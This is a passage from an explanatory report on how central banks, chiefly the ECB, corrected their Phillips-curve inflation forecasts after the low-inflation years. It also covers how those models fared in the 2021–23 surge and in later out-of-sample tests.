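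Sweden's Riksbank replaced its structural model, Ramses, with MAJA, which Vesna Corbo and Ingvar Strid described in 2020. MAJA models Sweden and its main trading partners as two linked economies, so a forecaster can trace how a shock abroad reaches Swedish prices. This accounts for foreign influences more thoroughly than adding another import price to a Phillips curve. The approach suits a small, open economy better than the euro area.

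In New Zealand, the central bank's economists put more weight on recent inflation when modelling expectations. With half the weight on recent inflation, a year of 3% inflation would raise the worked model's next forecast by about 0.28 points more than fixed expectations would. Unlike subtracting a fixed amount, this correction therefore reverses when inflation rises, but it also makes the forecast more sensitive to temporary shocks.

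The Bank of Japan's most visible corrections were to its forecasts. In 2018 it stopped giving a date for reaching 2% inflation, which removed the most obvious evidence of error but did not better explain why inflation was low.

### Changes of strategy

Central banks also changed their policy strategies. SUERF (2023) attributes a broad reassessment of policy frameworks to persistently low inflation and the fall in equilibrium interest rates. In August 2020 the Federal Reserve said that after long periods of inflation below 2% it would aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time. In July 2021 the ECB replaced its target of "below, but close to 2%" with a symmetric 2% target and accepted that inflation might run moderately above it for a while when interest rates were near their lower bound. Inflation then surged, and both banks revised their strategies in 2025. ECB staff prepared *A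 strategic view on the economic and inflation environment* for that bank's assessment. In June the ECB kept the 2% target but stressed forceful or persistent action against large, lasting deviations in either direction. In August the Federal Reserve dropped its promise to make up for past periods of low inflation.

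## Testing the corrected models

Every correction improves the worked model's 2018 forecast, but that proves little, because economists would choose these corrections with the errors of 2013–18 in mind. A fairer test is to apply a corrected model to years that did not influence its design.

### How an out-of-sample test works

Jarociński and Lenza used a test of this kind to choose among their output gaps. An economist estimates a model on data up to a past date, forecasts inflation over the following year, then moves forward a quarter and repeats the exercise up to the present. She compares the errors with those of a simple rule:

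relative error = root mean square error of the model ÷ root mean square error of the rule

A common benchmark for inflation forecasts is the rule that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. The rule ignores slack and expectations, so a Phillips curve that can't beat it doesn't help a forecaster. When a model's forecast error is divided by the rule's, a figure below 1 means the model did better.

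The worked model fails this test for 2014–18. When it starts each year from actual inflation, its root mean square error is 0.37 points, compared with 0.04 for the rule. Rounding actual inflation to 1.0% in every year makes the rule look more accurate than it was, but a forecast of no change always does well when inflation hardly moves.

The test is too lenient if it uses revised data that no forecaster had at the time. Where the original figures are available, the economist can repeat the test with them.

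### Phillips curves against simple rules

In *Does the Phillips curve help to forecast euro area inflation?*, Bańbura and Bobeica (2020) ran such a test on euro area inflation excluding energy. They made forecasts one year ahead for 1994–2018, usually estimating each model on the previous 15 years. Their main benchmark was a model by Stock and Watson that separates inflation into a slow trend and temporary noise and uses the trend as its forecast. This benchmark was slightly more accurate than the last-year rule.

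Simple Phillips curves did worse than this benchmark before the launch of the euro, before the financial crisis and after the sovereign debt crisis, though the difference was statistically significant only in the 1990s. They overpredicted inflation in the 1990s and after 2013 because their forecasts returned to a fixed average from earlier, higher-inflation years.

Letting the average move was the most useful correction. Bańbura and Bobeica's preferred version was:

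new trend = 0.95 × last quarter's trend + 0.05 × this quarter's inflation

Over a year this replaces about 19% of the old trend, almost the same as the worked model's moving anchor with *w* at 0.2. It improved the forecasts in most of the sample, including the low-inflation years. A trend taken from long-run surveys also worked well until those years, when the surveys stayed too high.

Other changes helped less:

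- Letting the slope and other coefficients vary over time brought little or no gain.
- Import prices, oil prices and exchange rates didn't improve the forecasts, probably because they are so hard to forecast themselves.
- Estimates of slack from international institutions did better than simple statistical ones during the recovery, because they showed a less tight labour market. But ECB staff already had their own such estimates, so this could not have corrected the published projections.
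- Averaging 36 versions of each equation made the forecasts more accurate, especially when inflation was hard to forecast.

Bańbura and Bobeica repeated the main comparisons for the period from 2005 on, using the data available at the time. The moving trend still beat the benchmark after the sovereign debt crisis, while most other models got worse.

American evidence also favours simple methods. Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, compared a large set of methods and found that surveys of forecasters beat models, often by a wide margin. A simple glide path, which moves smoothly from the surveyed estimate for the current quarter to the long-run survey forecast, did about as well. If those are 1.2% and 2.0%, for example, the path might rise by 0.1 percentage points a quarter for two years.

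The ECB's projections behaved in roughly the same way after 2013, when they kept returning to about 1.8%. A method that had done well in earlier American data did badly in the euro area once the long-run forecast was too high.

Even the best methods gain little over a simple rule. Bargman, Medda and Sedai Sharma's *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (2026) reports that the surveys in Faust and Wright's comparison reduced typical errors by less than 20% at horizons of up to a year. In their own test on US core inflation from 1983 to early 2025, Bargman, Medda and Sedai Sharma combined the usual Phillips curve variables into a single index of price pressure, using 3,968 random combinations. The index beat ordinary Phillips curves six to eight quarters ahead, but its gains over simple statistical models were small. According to Central Banking's *Fed paper finds ways to boost forecast performance*,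 Fulton and Hubrich also found simple models "hard to beat" for US inflation, although combining models helped.

### Choosing a correction that fits the puzzle years

If an economist tries 20 corrections without merit, and each independently has a 10% chance of fitting the low-inflation years by luck, the probability that at least one fits is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The seven low-inflation years are also a single episode, so fitting all of them is closer to passing one test than seven.

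Bańbura and Bobeica tested a model in which every coefficient drifts over time. After 2013 its forecasts were largely unbiased, so in 2018 it would have looked like a good replacement for the models that kept overpredicting. Over the whole test, however, it did worst of the newer models they tried. A model that tied trend inflation to long-run surveys did well for most of the sample but overpredicted after 2013.

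Bereau, Faubert and Schmidt (2023) adapted forecasts to low inflation using quantile regression, which estimates separate relationships for low, middling and high inflation. They found that euro area inflation is more persistent when it is low, and accounting for this made forecasts more accurate in periods of persistently low inflation. But forecasters still have to recognise when such a period is ending, and the relationship for low inflation does not help them do that.

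### The underprediction of 2021–23

The surge in inflation after the pandemic was a much harder test. In December 2021, ECB staff projected underlying inflation of 1.9% for 2022 and 1.7% for 2023, but it turned out to be 3.9% and 4.9%. Their errors for headline inflation were larger. Angelini, Darracq Paries and Zimic (2025), in *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model*, calculate that by the end of 2022 headline inflation was 8 percentage points above the December 2021 projections.

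Other central banks did no better. In December 2020 the median Federal Reserve policymaker projected PCE inflation of 1.8% for the end of 2021, but it was about 5.5%. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2022), in *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections*, found that the ECB, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England made broadly similar errors for the last quarter of 2021. The Bank of Japan, by contrast, overpredicted inflation in the fiscal year to March 2022, when cuts in mobile phone charges took about 1.1 percentage points off its main inflation measure.

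Energy was the main reason for the early errors. Wholesale gas prices in the last quarter of 2021 were 540% higher than a year before, a rise that futures prices had not predicted. Chahad and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the ECB's errors up to early 2022 to its assumptions, mostly those about energy prices. For the first quarter of 2022, the assumptions accounted for 1.6 points of a 2.0-point error, the largest at that horizon since staff projections began in 1998. Assuming constant oil prices instead of using futures would barely have reduced the errors.

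The assumptions explain less of the later errors. In *An updated assessment of short-term inflation projections by Eurosystem and ECB staff* (2023), Chahad and colleagues find that the assumptions leave 50% of the error unexplained in the third quarter of 2022 and almost 100% in the fourth. The fourth-quarter figure is less serious than it sounds, because the total error was by then back within its pre-pandemic range.

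Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024), in *An update on the accuracy of recent Eurosystem/ECB staff projections*, calculate that even with perfect foresight of oil and gas prices, the models would have greatly underpredicted consumer energy prices in 2022 and overpredicted them in early 2023. In some countries, higher wholesale electricity prices reached households almost at once instead of after the usual three to twelve months. Government measures to hold down energy bills made the link between wholesale and consumer prices even harder to predict.

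Angelini and colleagues used ECB-BASE to attribute about 70% of the errors to energy and food prices. They also found that the model underestimated how far higher prices would feed into wages and then back into prices. Their 70% and the earlier three-quarters cover different periods and methods, but both rely on estimated elasticities. If energy costs reached other prices faster than those elasticities imply, the estimated energy share is too low.

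The International Monetary Fund made similar errors in many countries. In *How We Missed the Inflation Surge* (2023), Christoffer Koch and Diaa Noureldin found that its forecasts from early 2021 to autumn 2022 tended to underpredict inflation, a bias that grew and then faded. The forecasts also responded too slowly to news, as the ECB's had in the low-inflation years. Koch and Noureldin link the 2021 errors for core inflation to a strong recovery in demand, strained supply chains, a shift in spending from services to goods, and tight labour markets. In advanced economies, the errors were larger where governments had announced more stimulus in 2020. Forecasters knew about that stimulus, so they could perhaps have avoided part of the error, but the result depends on a few large economies.

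### Whether the corrections made it worse

Any correction that lowered forecasts in 2018 would also have lowered them in 2022 if left in place. To illustrate the effect on accuracy, the table compares the worked model's typical errors in the puzzle years with those in 2022–24. Underlying inflation was about 3.9%, 4.9% and 2.8% in those three years, after 1.5% in 2021. Each forecast starts from the previous year's actual inflation, and the output gap is set at zero for 2022–24.

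| Forecasting rule | Root mean square error, 2014–18 | Root mean square error, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 0.37 | 1.75 |
| Subtract the average overprediction of 2014–18 (0.26 points) | 0.27 | 1.94 |
| Let the anchor follow past inflation, with *w* at 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.97 |
| Repeat last year's inflation | 0.04 | 1.93 |
| Always forecast 1.0%, as an equation re-estimated on 2014–18 would | 0.00 | 2.99 |

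The rule that fits the puzzle years perfectly has by far the largest error in the surge, while the uncorrected model, which fits the puzzle years worst, has the smallest. Most of the corrections add only about 0.2 points to the uncorrected model's error of 1.75, so they would have made a bad forecast slightly worse. Refitting the whole equation to the low-inflation years would have made it much worse.

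The moving anchor also recovers as inflation rises. It adds 0.36 points to the 2022 error but only 0.09 to the 2023 error, because the high inflation of 2022 raised the anchor. In 2024 the model with the moving anchor overpredicts by more than the uncorrected model, because the anchor still includes part of the temporary surge.

Direct evidence from the central banks is limited. The ECB's evaluations break down its forecast errors by assumption and by index component, but they don't rerun the 2021 projections with older versions of the models. Its corrections probably didn't do much harm, because staff were still overpredicting underlying inflation in early 2021. The last update of the New Area-Wide Model also came too late to affect the 2021 projections. Staff judgement may have kept some forecasts too low after years of overprediction, but the published breakdowns can't show whether it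 did.

### Evidence on the slope

The surge in inflation revived the idea that the Phillips curve bends. Benigno and Eggertsson argue that in the United States it is almost flat until employers run short of workers and steep after that. This would explain why falling unemployment did little to raise inflation for most of the 2010s and why prices rose rapidly in 2021. But American job vacancies already outnumbered unemployed people in 2018 and 2019, when core inflation was below 2%. If the curve bends where vacancies equal unemployment, inflation should have shown some sign of it in those years.

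Neri, Conflitti and Lin (2026), in *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve*, used country-level data to estimate the euro area slope separately for several periods. The table shows how much annualised monthly inflation excluding energy changes when unemployment rises by one percentage point relative to its natural rate. They ran nine versions, combining three equations with three measures of the unemployment gap.

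| Period | One version, which controls for past and energy inflation | Range of the nine versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–12 | −0.65 | −0.31 to −0.91 |
| 2013–19 | −0.29 | +0.14 to −0.31 |
| 2020–21 | −1.51 | −1.30 to −3.15 |
| 2022–23 | −2.08 | −1.76 to −7.37 |
| 2024–25 | −1.11 | −0.07 to −1.32 |

All nine versions give a steeper curve in 2022–23 than in 2013–19. Neri and colleagues attribute this to firms changing their prices more often, which lets them respond sooner to changes in costs and demand. About 7.8% of prices changed each month from late 2013 to early 2022, and 11.9% from March 2022 to April 2023. The share then fell back to 8.6%.

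The size of this effect is much less certain than its direction. In one of the equations for individual countries, the slope is −0.51 when the frequency of price changes is at its average, and each extra point of frequency adds −0.10, so four extra points give a slope of −0.91. In the matching equation for the euro area as a whole, four extra points give −0.93 − 1.72 × 4, or about −7.8, which is more than eight times as steep.

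A steep Phillips curve also can't have caused the surge by itself, because the unemployment gap was close to zero. Neri and colleagues attribute much of the rise in inflation to more frequent price changes, beyond their effect on the slope. But inflation is the share of prices that change times the average size of the change, so frequency is partly a measure of inflation itself. Costs are still more likely to have started the surge.

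Neri's team estimate that the Phillips curve was flatter in 2013–19 than before, although Koester and colleagues had found no meaningful change. Even if Neri's team are right, a flatter curve can't explain the low inflation of 2017–19. Their work does show the danger of estimating a model only on calm years. In their structural model, a large rise in costs reduces by nine percentage points the share of firms that leave prices unchanged, whereas an equally large fall barely affects that share. Data from 2013–19, when costs mostly fell or grew slowly, would therefore reveal little about the effects of a large rise.

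### Expectations, supply and margins

Beaudry and co-authors dispute the bent Phillips curve for the United States. Neri and colleagues summarise this work as finding that higher inflation expectations matter more than labour market tightness. Short-run expectations rose during the surge, but long-run expectations were much more stable. Professional forecasters' long-run expectations for the euro area stayed close to 2% while headline inflation peaked at 10.6%.

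The later fall in inflation also fits anchored expectations. With a zero output gap and expected inflation of 1.9%, the worked model forecasts 3.4% for 2024, after 4.9% in 2023. With expected inflation equal to the previous year's inflation, the forecast would have been 4.9%. Underlying inflation was 2.8%, below both forecasts but much closer to the 3.4% forecast.

This makes it harder to believe that people in the 2010s had simply come to expect whatever inflation they had recently seen, though their expectations may still have slipped modestly, as the surveys showed. Neri and colleagues put average core inflation at 2.6% from May 2023 to June 2025, well above the 1.1% of 2008–21, so a trend of about 1% was at least not permanent. But the surge itself may have raised the trend, and the 2.6% average includes months when the surge's effects were still fading, so it doesn't show what firms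 and workers expected in 2019.

The surge made supply shocks look more important. Using a large VAR to separate the causes of the rise in underlying inflation, ECB staff found that supply shocks, mainly gas prices and disrupted supply chains, accounted for most of it, as Chahad and colleagues report in their 2024 update. Demand became important only from 2022. Standard Phillips curves allow for such shocks through import or oil prices, which were poor substitutes for gas prices and delivery delays. This supports the view that forecasters also missed supply influences before 2020, but it doesn't show how large those influences were, particularly if prices respond less to falling costs than to rising ones.

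Chahad and colleagues suggested in 2022 that firms passed on more of their higher energy costs than usual because their profit margins, squeezed before the pandemic, left little room to absorb them. That would fit the idea that shrinking margins had held inflation down in 2017–19. The evidence is indirect, since energy costs rose so much that firms with normal margins might also have passed them on.

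The surge adds little to the debate about hidden slack. If the gap were one point lower than measured, the worked model's forecast would be 0.2 points lower in the first year, which is too small a difference to detect when the errors are 2 points.

### Newer methods and their accuracy

The ECB's accuracy recovered in 2023. One-quarter-ahead errors for headline inflation returned to roughly their pre-pandemic size, while those for underlying inflation shrank but stayed fairly large. The longer evaluation by Chahad and colleagues covers forecasts for mid-2012 to early 2024, so it takes in both the missing inflation and the surge:

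| Horizon | Typical error, headline inflation | Typical error, underlying inflation | Reduction in headline error if all assumptions had been correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.71 | 0.33 | 23% |
| Four quarters | 2.40 | 1.18 | 29% |
| Eight quarters | 2.66 | 1.49 | 40% |

The last column leaves out gas prices, so better assumptions could have removed more of the error, but a large part would have remained.

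Staff responded to the surge by adding assumptions for gas and electricity prices, which they had previously inferred from oil prices. In March 2023, they also began publishing their projections with fan charts, which show a range of likely outcomes. Chahad and colleagues report that staff now use a machine-learning model to cross-check the projections.

That model is a quantile regression forest, which Michele Lenza, Inès Moutachaker and Joan Paredes described in 2023. It consists of many decision trees, each built from a different random part of the data. Each tree groups past quarters by simple conditions, such as whether inflation was above 2% or energy prices were rising quickly. To make a forecast, the model finds the past quarters that the trees group with the current one and uses the inflation that followed them to estimate a range of possible outcomes. Forecasters don't have to assume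 in advance whether the Phillips curve is straight or curved.

Lenza and his co-authors found the forest competitive with good linear models and survey forecasts. Its central forecasts for the euro area also closely tracked the ECB's own, which suggests that staff judgement already accounts for some nonlinear relationships that the ECB's mostly linear models miss. But a forest can't forecast inflation above the highest rate in its data, because it only reweights past outcomes. One trained on 1999–2020 could not have predicted 10% inflation. A forest may be more useful now that the data include a surge.

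Energy prices have since tested the ECB's forecasts again. In September 2025 staff projected headline inflation of 1.7% for 2026, according to The Sofia Globe (2025). By March 2026 the projection had risen to 2.6%, an increase the ECB (2026) attributed mainly to the war in the Middle East. Staff also raised their 2026 projection for underlying inflation to 2.3% because they expected higher energy costs to feed into other prices. The June edition of the ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area* (2026) includes alternative scenarios for the conflict, for which staff calibrated the indirect and second-round effects of energy costs on other prices. Their models had underestimated these effects in 2022.
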